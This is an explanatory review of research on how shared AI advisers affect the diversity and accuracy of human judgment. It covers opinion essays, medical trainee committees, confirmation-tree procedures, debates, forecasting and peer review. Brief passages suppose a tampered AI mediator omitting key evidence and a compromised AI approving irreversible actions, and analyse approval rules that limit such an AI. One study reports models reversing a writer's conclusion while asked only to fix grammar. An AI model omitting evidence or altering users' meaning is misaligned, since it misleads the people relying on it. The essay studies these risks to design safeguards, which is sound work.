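Reviewers who use different companies' AI products may still be pushed toward the same opinions, because the products may lean the same way. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times* with answers to the same questions from five companies' models. Within each debate, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically answered that people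 should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this.

On questions with two clear sides, the models supported the proposition in 56% of their essays, compared with 50% for the human writers. They also took a strong position less often, in 63% of essays compared with 76%. The newspaper invited its contributors, probably seeking disagreement, so people in general may have less varied opinions than these writers. The study did not test whether reading the essays changes anyone's mind. But if the essays do persuade readers, people who consult different companies' models will often be persuaded by the same case.

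Sourati and colleagues argue that the models share a lean towards the values of English-speaking and wealthier populations. They also cite evidence that asking a model to answer as a member of another group often produces only that group's average view or a stereotype.

### Advisers that keep people apart

AI assistants can influence people's opinions without making them more alike. The two assistants in the social media experiment pushed in opposite directions, and their users' opinions ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If half of a panel used each assistant, the pushes would almost cancel and the variance of its members' opinions would rise by about 4%. This could happen outside the laboratory if people choose tools that match their politics. AIhub compares this to social media, where people's choices can produce echo chambers.

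An assistant may also adapt to whoever is using it. Jakesch and colleagues found that an instruction at the start of the text was not enough to keep their assistants slanted. If a participant argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions shifted to that side. The researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even then, 62% of suggestions supported the intended side when the assistant completed a sentence the participant had begun, compared with 86% when it wrote the whole sentence. Without these instructions, its suggestions would probably have matched most writers' views.

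If people come to believe what they write, an assistant that goes along with a writer's opinions will probably strengthen them. Suppose an agreeable adviser moves the three analysts' estimates of the chance of an invasion from 20%, 50% and 80% to 10%, 50% and 90%. Their mean estimate stays the same, but predictive diversity rises from 600 to about 1,070. Their errors are as independent as before, so a vote would still benefit from their differences. But the adviser has not corrected anyone, and the two analysts who began furthest apart are now more confident and may be harder to persuade in discussion.

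Even an adviser that adapts to each user may give like-minded users the same reasons. Among the *New York Times* contributors who made the same main argument, 41% of the supporting points were unique, compared with 9% for the models. The researchers then gave each model a contributor's main argument, background and tone and asked for an essay from that person's perspective, but this only partly closed the gap. Personalised advisers could therefore leave a panel's votes divided while narrowing the range of reasons on each side.

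An AI that mediates between panel members could bring their opinions together, and whether this helps depends on what it passes on. Suppose the three analysts hold their original estimates, and the third has learned that the army is moving field hospitals to the border. If the mediator tells the other two and they revise their estimates to 70% and 75%, predictive diversity falls from 600 to about 17, and the panel is better informed. A mediator that only urged the three to compromise might bring them just as close together, around 50%, but the panel would lose the benefit of the third analyst's knowledge.

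People, like the mixed groups of AI models that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested, should gain most from discussion when each brings something the others lack. But a mediator that summarises everyone's reasons is also a shared adviser. If someone has tampered with it, it could leave out the field hospitals, and the two analysts who never knew about them would have no reason to suspect an omission.

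### Averages and spread

All these experiments mainly report changes in average opinions or judgments. A change in the average can't show homogenization on its own, because moving everyone by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, if an adviser moves three estimates from 40%, 50% and 60% to 45%, 55% and 65%, the mean rises five points but predictive diversity stays the same.

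Glickman and Sharot's figures for the faces suggest that the bias affected the group as a whole without making its members noticeably more alike. On average, people called 49.9% of the sets sad before they worked with the classifier and 56.3% while they worked with it. Both averages had a standard error of 1.1 points, which, with fifty participants, implies a standard deviation between people of about 8 points in both phases.

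In Vicente and Matute's 199-person experiment, individual error rates on the mislabelled samples varied more among people with the AI (a standard deviation of 39 points) than in the unaided group (15 points), because some people followed the AI's labels and others ignored them. But those who followed the labels all made the same mistake on the same samples, so a researcher who looked only at how much people differed would have missed the damage to a panel.

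To find out whether shared advice makes opinions converge, researchers would have to compare how much final answers vary among people who share an adviser and among people who have none. They could use data from the second *Science Advances* experiment for part of this comparison, since it recorded each participant's opinion weeks before the writing task.

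## Experiments on judgments that can be marked right or wrong

Diagnoses, forecasts and factual estimates have right answers, so researchers can combine people's judgments into a verdict, measure the dependence penalty, and look separately at the cases in which the adviser is wrong. Experiments on opinions can show that an adviser changes people's views, but not that it makes a panel wrong more often, because most opinions can't be marked right or wrong.

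Two experiments on factual estimates predate AI advice. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues let people revise their estimates after seeing those of other participants. The estimates moved closer together and people grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate became no more accurate. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that when everyone had similar influence, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate even as the estimates became more alike. When one central member influenced everyone else, the group's error was more likely to grow. An AI model that every checker consults is in much the same position as that central member.

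### Novices diagnosing lung cancer

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a shared AI adviser's effect on panels. It reports two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans.

The 336 trainees in Study 1 attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Each then looked at 30 chest scans and decided whether the nodule, a small growth in the lung, was malignant or benign. Laboratory tests after surgery had confirmed that half of the nodules were malignant. The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability that it was malignant, and listed seven of its features, such as its volume. The researchers randomly assigned 84 trainees each to have this help in the workshop only, during the task only, in both, or in neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly,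 and the trainees knew that it could be wrong.

He and colleagues simulated committees by taking every possible set of three trainees within each group, 95,284 in all, and using the majority's diagnosis of each scan. The dependence penalty is the difference between a committee's accuracy and the accuracy the same three people would have if their errors were independent. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the possible gain from voting the committees achieved.

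| AI help | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors | Dependence penalty (points) | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 35% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 26% |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 76% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 79% |

Committees whose members had AI help during the task were much more accurate than unaided committees, and their penalty was less than half as large. In the example of the nine reviewers, by contrast, sharing an adviser created a penalty of nearly ten points.

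The nine reviewers began with independent errors, so a shared adviser could only make them more alike. The trainees' errors were already alike because they had attended the same lecture and found the same scans difficult. They tended to see cancer where there was none. Unaided committees called 41.5% of the benign scans malignant but missed only 17.5% of the cancers.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most members make. If 70% of trainees misread a scan, a committee of three will misread it 78% of the time. If an adviser that is right about the scan brings that share down to 25%, the committee will misread it only 16% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened with AI help during the task, when committees called only 13.2% of the benign scans malignant. The AI's mistakes could have created new shared errors, but it made only five, and trainees often rejected its answer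 on those scans.

He and colleagues suggest another reason. During the task, each trainee could compare the AI's reading of a scan with her own, and so develop her own way of judging scans. The AI help in the workshop gave everyone the same worked examples and may have taught them all to approach scans the same way. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how the trainees reasoned.

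Committees with help only during the task missed 21.6% of the cancers, compared with 17.5% for unaided committees and 9.1% for committees with help in both phases. A hospital that cared mainly about missed cancers would rank the groups differently from one that used overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally.

The committees that had AI help only during the task were also no better than the AI alone. They were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the AI. Only the committees that had help in both phases did better than the AI, by about five percentage points.

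### How much of the change is due to accuracy

He and colleagues also gave each trainee a common-error score. For each scan she misread, they counted how many others in her group also misread it, then averaged these counts. The mean score was 47.1 in the unaided group, 41.3 with AI in the workshop only, 25.7 with AI during the task only, and 21.2 with AI in both.

These scores fall whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if the mistakes overlap as much as before. If each group's mistakes were spread at random over the scans, an average of 26.7 of the other 83 trainees would share any given mistake in the unaided group, where people were wrong 32.2% of the time, and 20.3 would in the group with AI during the task only, where people were wrong 24.5% of the time. Higher accuracy therefore explains about 6 of the 21 points by which the score fell. The rest reflects less overlap, since the unaided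 group's score was about 20 points above its chance level and the other group's was only about 5 points above its own.

Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily shrink the dependence penalty. Three independent judges who are each right 67.8% of the time gain 7.8 points by voting. If they are each right 81.3% of the time, they gain 9.5 points, so they have more to lose when their errors overlap. The gain peaks when each judge is right about 79% of the time. If the trainees with AI in both phases had lost the same share of this gain as the unaided group, their penalty would have been about 6 points rather than 2. Their smaller penalty is therefore a sign that their errors were less similar.

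The two measures give conflicting results for AI help in the workshop alone, which lowered the common-error score but raised the penalty from 5.1 to 6.4 points. The difference between the penalties may not mean much, however. He and colleagues tested it by drawing 5,000 sets of committees from the same trainees and the same 30 scans. Repeating the draw makes the result look statistically secure, but doesn't show whether other trainees or scans would give the same ranking.

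### The scans that the AI misread

He and colleagues did not report how accurate the committees were on the five scans that the AI got wrong, which is the most important figure for judging the trainees as a safeguard. They did report how often individual trainees rejected the AI's answer. Those who had help only during the task rejected it 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% when it was right. Those who had help in both phases rejected it 66% of the time when it was wrong and 16% when it was right.

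Since there were only two possible answers, trainees who rejected a wrong one were right, which happened about two-thirds of the time on the scans that the AI misread. Because this is more than half, if the rate was similar on all five scans, a large enough panel would have outvoted the AI's mistakes, and a committee of three would have been right about 74% of the time. But if most trainees had followed the AI on two of the scans and hardly any had on the other three, the committees would have failed on those two.

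We also don't know how unaided trainees did on the same five scans. If they were right more than two-thirds of the time, the AI's advice lowered accuracy on those scans. The unaided group's average over all 30 scans was 68%, so the drop was probably small unless those five were unusually easy for people.

He and colleagues argue that training with AI taught people to tell good advice from bad. To test how trainees handled bad advice, they counted the AI as calling a scan malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. By this standard, trainees who had AI help in both training and the task rejected wrong answers more often than those who had it only in the task (81% compared with 71%). But if the AI rated a malignant nodule 90% likely to be cancer, this rule counts the rating as a mistake, and it counts a trainee who agreed with the rating as having rejected the AI's answer. With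 the ordinary cutoff of 50%, the two groups rejected wrong answers equally often, though the trainees with help in both phases accepted correct answers more often.

### What remained when the AI was gone

Study 2 had 240 new participants, who all judged the last 15 scans without AI. One group had used the full AI on the first 15 scans. Another had seen a reduced version in the workshop that showed only the nodule's outline and the probability. The third never had AI.

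On the last 15 scans, committees from the group that had used the full AI were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the group without AI. The penalty was 2.6 points for the full-AI group and 5.2 for the group without AI. Part of this difference is due to accuracy, because people who are right 88% of the time have less to gain from voting than people who are right 78% of the time. If the full-AI group had lost the same share of the possible gain as the group without AI, its penalty would have been about 4.5 points, so most of the difference reflects less similar errors.

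The reduced AI in the workshop raised committee accuracy to 86.1%, but the penalty was 5.8 points, slightly larger than without AI. The common-error score fell by 2.5 points, less than the 3.6 points that higher accuracy alone would produce, so the AI made people more accurate without making their errors less alike.

These results contrast with those of Glickman and Sharot, whose participants picked up a classifier's bias and kept it in their own first answers. The results probably differ because the classifier exaggerated a single bias, whereas the hospital's AI was right on most scans and trainees could examine the evidence for themselves. While they had the AI, the trainees in Study 2 rejected 76% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. An adviser whose mistakes followed a pattern that novices couldn't see might have left them with a shared error.

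The findings may not apply to other panels. The participants were novices with a cash incentive to be accurate. The AI was a specialised image classifier that gave a probability beside a scan that remained fully visible. A chatbot that summarises a long file may leave a checker with less to compare its answer against. The committees never discussed a case, and no one had tampered with the AI.

### Letting checkers choose their aids

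The trainees in each group all had the same adviser. Atwell and Twyman, whose crowds did better when members chose their own decision aids than when they received the aids at random, call the difference in the two crowds' squared errors the choice effect:

choice effect = squared error with random aids − squared error with chosen aids

They use this comparison to separate the value of choosing from the value of the information in the aids. A crowd can gain from choosing even if few of its members pick the best aid. For example, suppose inflation is 3%. One aid leads people to predict 2.5%, another 2%, and a third 4.2%. If everyone uses the first aid, which is the most accurate, the crowd's prediction is half a point too low. If half use the second and half the third, everyone is at least a full point off, but the crowd's average is 3.1%.

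This comparison shows that people's errors can overlap less when they choose their own aids than when aids are assigned at random. That is some reason to let checkers choose their sources, but the benefit would disappear if most of them chose the same convenient chatbot. The comparison does not measure what a panel loses when its members share one adviser, because the participants with random aids also used different aids from one another.

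### Keeping the AI's judgment separate

Another approach is to have a person and an AI judge the case separately, without showing the person the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with about 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure, rather than running it live, by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI.

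The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Weak performers gained the most, with people in the bottom third improving by 8 points over ordinary AI advice, compared with about 2 points for those in the top third.

The confirmation tree was correct about 10 percentage points more often than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree was more accurate overall.

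This is because the procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. Let p be the chance that a person judging alone is right. When the AI is wrong, the verdict is right only if both people are right, which happens with probability p². When the AI is right, the verdict is wrong only if both people are wrong, so it is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For people who are right 70% of the time, these probabilities are 49% and 91%.

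Someone who sees the AI's advice can avoid some of its mistakes by keeping her own answer. In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. In the confirmation tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The confirmation tree uses more of the AI's correct answers because nobody has to change her mind, but it also lets more of the AI's mistakes through.

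A safeguard should be compared with unaided people. When the AI was wrong, unaided people did best, about 5 points better than people with AI advice and 17 points better than the confirmation tree. When the AI was right, the confirmation tree did best, followed by people with AI advice and then unaided people.

The best procedure therefore depends on how bad it is to let one of the AI's mistakes through. In a hundred cases, the confirmation tree gets about 8 more right than ordinary advice among the 77 where the AI is right, and about 3 fewer among the 23 where it is wrong. If letting through a mistake is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, ordinary advice is better than the confirmation tree. If it is more than about three and a half times as bad, unaided judgment is better than either. Destroying the last samples of a virus by mistake would easily exceed that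 threshold.

An institution could keep the separation but let a proposal go ahead only if every decision maker in a sequence approves it, a structure that organisation theorists call a "hierarchy". Suppose the AI wrongly approves an irreversible action, and each person who judges alone has a 30% chance of making the same mistake. Under the confirmation tree, the action goes ahead 51% of the time, because either person's mistake is enough. If the AI and one person must both approve it, with no tiebreaker, it goes ahead 30% of the time. If the AI and two people must all approve it, it goes ahead 9% of the time. However, the AI and two people would approve only 49% of the actions that the AI rightly supports.

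Under this kind of rule, a compromised AI can block good actions but can't push a bad one past a person who objects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that developers can choose which kind of error a model makes more often. An institution could therefore use a model that objects readily and leave people to decide which objections are sound.

The same paper found that, in six datasets, the confirmation tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The tree is appealing partly because people tend to agree more with one another than with a machine, so an AI adds a more independent vote than a third person would. But in the paper's simulations, when human and AI decisions were nearly the same, the tree could no longer beat both the majority vote and the AI alone. Checkers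 who use the same AI in the rest of their work may bring its habits to the cases they judge separately, in which case the vote would count the AI's opinion more than once.

### Several AI advisers at once

A checker who distrusts one AI might ask several. *More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment on this with 260 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model wrote an explanation for each of their predictions.

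People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. People also did better with three AIs than with one in the dating task, but not significantly better in the reoffending task. With five AIs, they did not do significantly better than with one in any task.

How much the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. In the income task, people who disagreed with the majority of three AIs changed their answer 84% of the time when all three agreed, but only 44% of the time when one dissented. The pattern was the same in the other tasks, but people switched less often.

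People were much more likely to keep a correct answer when one AI dissented than when all the AIs were wrong. People whose first answer was right, and who then saw three AIs agree on the wrong one, kept their own answer only 21% of the time in the income task, 42% in the reoffending task and 32% in the dating task. With one dissenting AI, the figures were 60%, 75% and 65%. These figures are rough because each participant saw few such cases, but the gap is large and in the same direction in every task.

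More disagreement did not always help. When five AIs split four to one, people became more accurate after reading the advice in all three tasks. When the AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve, and in two of the tasks they became less confident. Some participants said the conflicting advice confused them.

Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style had no clear effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on them. The experimenters had expected human-like advisers to create more pressure to conform.

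The researchers chose models whose predictions varied from case to case. Commercial AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a checker who consults three of them will see them agree on a wrong answer more often than three unrelated advisers would. She may then be less likely to defend a correct answer than if she had asked only one. Participants who had been right kept their answer against a single AI's wrong advice 49%, 73% and 56% of the time in the three tasks, well above the rates against three AIs that agreed.

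This experiment measured individuals and did not combine their answers into panels. The participants saw the same facts as the AIs, whereas a checker may know something that isn't in the file.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal is that checkers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This may make them more willing to defend their own view, and it leaves a record of what the panel thought before seeing the advice.

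The experiment on news stories that Lu and colleagues analysed tests the first benefit. Individual users gave the AI label less weight when they saw it after forming an impression than when they saw it before, but a wrong label made groups less accurate in either order.

All participants in *More Isn't Always Better* gave their own judgment before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't show whether judging first helped. It does show that recording an answer first does little to stop people being swayed by several advisers who agree.

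When people judge a case before seeing an adviser's wrong answer, whether their panel can outvote the adviser depends on how often they keep a correct answer. Suppose each of the nine reviewers is right 70% of the time on her own and never abandons a wrong answer that the AI shares. A large panel then outvotes the mistake only if its members keep more than about 71% of their correct answers after seeing the advice, which is the same threshold as for reviewers who sometimes follow an adviser.

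The experiments give figures on both sides of this boundary. With the 80% that Berger and colleagues found, a panel of nine corrects the adviser's mistake 64% of the time. With the 56% from the dating task, the panel corrects it only 25% of the time. Without advice, the panel would be right 90% of the time. The difference between 56% and 80% may come from the tasks, the participants or the way people received the advice, so an institution can't assume that its own checkers will reach 80%.

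The second benefit doesn't depend on reviewers sticking to their first judgments after they see the advice. If the institution counts only the recorded first judgments, the nine reviewers remain right 90% of the time whether the adviser is right or wrong. The institution gives up the adviser's help with the judgments themselves, but it could still use the advice to decide which cases need more work.

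It could also compare the majorities before and after the advice. Suppose the adviser is right 85% of the time, people keep 80% of their correct answers when the advice is wrong, and they adopt correct advice 34% of the time. The majority is then right in 93% of cases after the advice, up from 90% before it. The advice reverses the majority in about 11% of all cases, and the adviser is wrong in over a third of these reversals. Sending the reversals to a second panel that has not seen the advice would give that panel a small number of cases with an unusually high rate of AI mistakes.

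Both uses assume that the first judgment is the checker's own. That was no longer quite true of Glickman and Sharot's participants after many cases with a biased adviser. The trainees in Study 2, however, made better and more varied judgments after working with AI. An institution could find out which is happening to its checkers by occasionally giving them cases with known answers and no AI, and measuring whether their errors overlap more than they used to.

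### Discussion among people after the advice

Checkers who have read the same advice might still correct one another by talking about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a study with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known topic in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, defended the opposing statements.

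Reading a debate raised individual accuracy from 41% to 58%. In another condition, people could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement about half the time. Their accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). Hearing both sides from the same model was therefore more useful than hearing one, at least when one of the two debaters always defended the truth. In practice, someone would have to make sure that the correct answer was among those debated. A person who had tampered with the model would also control both debaters.

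In the discussion condition, groups of two to four people read the debate and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate people would have been if they had voted without discussion. The majority's accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. They report these as the largest gains among the methods with several judges. But most of the gain came from the debate. The average person in the combined data was right about 61% of the time after it, so majority voting added only about one point and confidence-weighted voting about four.

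Discussion probably added little because everyone in a group had read the same debate and few knew the subject, so they had little new to tell one another. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues likewise found that copies of one AI model gain nothing by discussing a question, while mixed groups gain a little. Carro and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the human judges with AI models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9%. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28%.

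The human groups were small and met only once, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from discussion. It also did not test the case where discussion should help most, when one member has evidence that neither the adviser nor the rest of the panel has seen.

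## Records of real writing, forecasting and research since 2022

Few of the experiments on AI advice lasted longer than a week, and participants worked on tasks researchers had set. Records of ordinary work cover many more people over several years, doing things they would have done anyway. Researchers can divide these records into those from before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

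Such records are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigned the tool at random and much else changed in the same years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Between 2022 and 2026, the conference nearly tripled in size, drew in new authors and turned towards AI as a subject. It had also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. Changes in a publisher's standard text can also create a false trend. The publisher's permission notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers that Kosch and colleagues sampled from 2020, but in only 6% of papers from 2019. Until they removed it, their measure of shared phrasing wrongly showed the latest papers becoming less alike.

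Researchers also have to guess who used AI, because writers seldom say. Most rely on detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from a model. Detectors make mistakes on individual texts, and different detectors can give very different estimates of how much text came from a model overall.

### Published writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the analysis in August 2026, and Nature Asia summarised it at the time. About 778,000 of the texts form a before-and-after record, made up of Reddit stories, local news articles from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The record runs from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. The researchers scored the complexity of each text and calculated how much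 the scores varied each month.

After ChatGPT's launch, this variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it was already falling, and the rate of decline nearly tripled. On Reddit, it had been roughly steady and began to fall. At Patch, it had been rising slightly, then dropped sharply at the launch and kept falling. A new chatbot could hardly have changed a news site's writing within weeks, so something else may have changed at Patch too.

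Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the statistical model estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data.

The finding that polishing preserves meaning comes from a separate test, in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished texts that people had written. With 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, polishing usually reduced the variance in complexity, by 21% to 50% where the fall was statistically significant. The variance rose in one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Across all the collections, 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the originals.

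A text can score this high and still reach a different conclusion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A checker who lets an assistant tidy her report could therefore submit an argument she didn't make.

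By contrast, Kosch and colleagues concluded from their 14,262 conference papers that the prose had not become homogenized, even though many of the papers' writers had evidently used AI. They reached this conclusion mainly because each paper's vocabulary had become more varied. Their main measure of variety rose by 19% between the 2021–2023 papers and the 2024–2026 papers. The word "delve", which early chatbots used often, appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 and 0.64 times in 2024, and it was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models.

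However, this measures variety within a paper, not across papers. The researchers' measure of shared phrasing is more relevant. It is the share of four-word sequences that occur in at least two of 25 papers from the same year. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell to 0.39% in 2026. The papers became slightly more alike, but the change began three years before the first conference whose authors could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably most common.

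Writers may also be reacting against AI. By 2026, "delve" had fallen back to 0.06 uses per 10,000 words, although "underscore", another word chatbots use often, kept rising. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

Other research also suggests that academic writing was converging before chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to identify authors' native languages from the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, with eight options that included American and British English. The better model was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. The fall in accuracy between the earliest papers and those from 2016 to 2022 was statistically significant,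 but the further fall after 2022 was not. Utami and Sasano think machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016, had already removed many traces of authors' first languages. But they had only 400 abstracts from each period, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of chatbots. When they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, the traces faded more than they had between the earliest and latest papers.

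### Forecasts on Metaculus

Forecasts have right answers, so a record of them could show whether people picked up the models' mistakes. Spiro found no clear sign of this in his 179 questions on Metaculus, but his data leave room for a sizeable effect. For each question, he took the community's last forecast before November 2022 and its first after the start of February 2023. He then estimated how far the change between them followed the eventual outcome and how far it followed the models' answers:

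change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' answer − earlier forecast)

Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance, the models gave it 80%, and the event happened. The formula predicts that the community's forecast would rise by about 3 percentage points, 0.9 of them due to the models. But the 95% confidence interval for the models' coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so in this example the models could move the forecast anywhere from 1.1 points away from their answer to 2.9 points towards it. Spiro says about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of the estimated size reliably, but the usual calculation gives about 1,300.

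The timing also makes an effect hard to find. In February 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and GPT-4 had not come out. Spiro compared the forecasts with the answers of three later models, which nobody could have consulted then. The community forecast is a median, so it barely moves if only a few people copy a model.

Spiro reports that the variance of the community's forecasts did not fall either. But he measured how much the median varied across questions, not how much forecasters differed on the same question. If every forecaster had switched to the median on every question, his measure would have stayed the same while predictive diversity fell to zero. Researchers would need individual forecasts to see whether forecasters converged.

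Spiro also calculated how much too high or too low people's and models' forecasts were, on average, for five subjects, including technology and health. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the community tended to overestimate the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was −0.28 on questions resolved later. Spiro suggests that the models inherited biases people already had by learning from the same news and public discussion. On this view, AI could confirm people's existing errors and make them harder to correct.

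The fall in the correlation from 0.87 to −0.28 is weak evidence that people and models diverged. The community overestimated technology events by 25 points before the launch and underestimated them by 8 points afterwards, but only eight technology questions were resolved in the later period. Without technology questions, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.41. The fall from 0.87 to −0.28 was not statistically significant in Spiro's own test.

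The correlation of 0.87 is also weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because people and models were forecasting the same events. If unusually few technology events happened, both would have overestimated them, wherever their forecasts came from. Spiro used the same average model errors in both comparisons. About three-quarters of the questions behind the community's errors were resolved before the launch, so if the models' errors came from the same set of questions, the models had more outcomes in common with the earlier human forecasts than with the later ones.

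It is still plausible that models learn common human mistakes. If they do, a shared adviser would tend to be wrong where a panel's members were already likely to be wrong. The panel would then lose less accuracy but still correct very few of the adviser's mistakes, as in the example of reviewers who have more difficulty with the cases the adviser gets wrong.

### Research topics and moves in Go

Scientists' choices of topic also affect how well they catch one another's mistakes. If everyone in a field works on the same problems with the same methods, errors elsewhere may go unnoticed. In a paper first circulated in 2024, Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by about 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues summarise the gain as three to five times the output and citations.

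Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the findings of Hao's team to language models, but Hao's team studied AI methods in general, including machine learning from long before ChatGPT. Scientists who use AI may also differ from those who don't, for example in funding or ambition, so AI may not have caused all of the gain in output. The narrowing of research topics could happen without anyone following a model's advice, because AI methods work best where there is plenty of data, and scientists who use them may gather around the same well-documented problems.

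A study that 刘 describes bears more directly on shared advice. Its researchers examined more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more articles each, and the articles became more alike in content as well as style. Like Doshi and Hauser's story writers, individual authors seem to have benefited while the range of work narrowed. But a surge in papers about AI would also make articles more alike.

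The game of Go is the best-known example of AI making people more inventive. Programs began to beat the best human players in 2016. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professionals played better afterwards and more often made moves nobody had played before. Players had apparently stopped relying on traditional sequences and begun to explore.

Novelty in this sense compares moves with those in past games, so it doesn't measure how alike players were in a given year. Professionals who trained with the same few programs could have replaced one shared tradition with another. Researchers could test this by comparing the moves different players chose in the same position in the same year. Go players also have reasons to differ that most checkers lack. An opponent who has studied the same program can prepare for the moves it usually recommends, so a player gains by being unpredictable.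 Players can't consult the program during a serious game, so they have to understand its moves well enough to use them without help.

### Peer reviewers who use AI

Academic peer reviewers are clearly checkers, since several judge the same paper and a senior colleague then weighs their reviews and scores. The fullest record of AI use in peer review comes from the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which received about 75,000 reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that makes an AI detector, estimated that 21% of them were written entirely by AI, which the conference had forbidden.

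That figure is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers. Pangram's tool classed 24% of the reviews as AI-written, while the other classed 5%. The results were closer for the share of reviews that involved any AI, at 56% and 66%, which includes reviews that people wrote and AI refined.

The difference affects how often a paper's reviewers share an adviser. If each paper has four reviewers and AI-written reviews are spread at random, a rate of 21% means about one paper in five has at least two AI-written reviews, and a rate of 5% means about one in seventy.

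Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 ICLR reviews, one written by a human and one by AI for each of 9,000 papers. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones. They write in the abstract that the AI scores were a full point higher, but the averages in their results differ by only 0.3.

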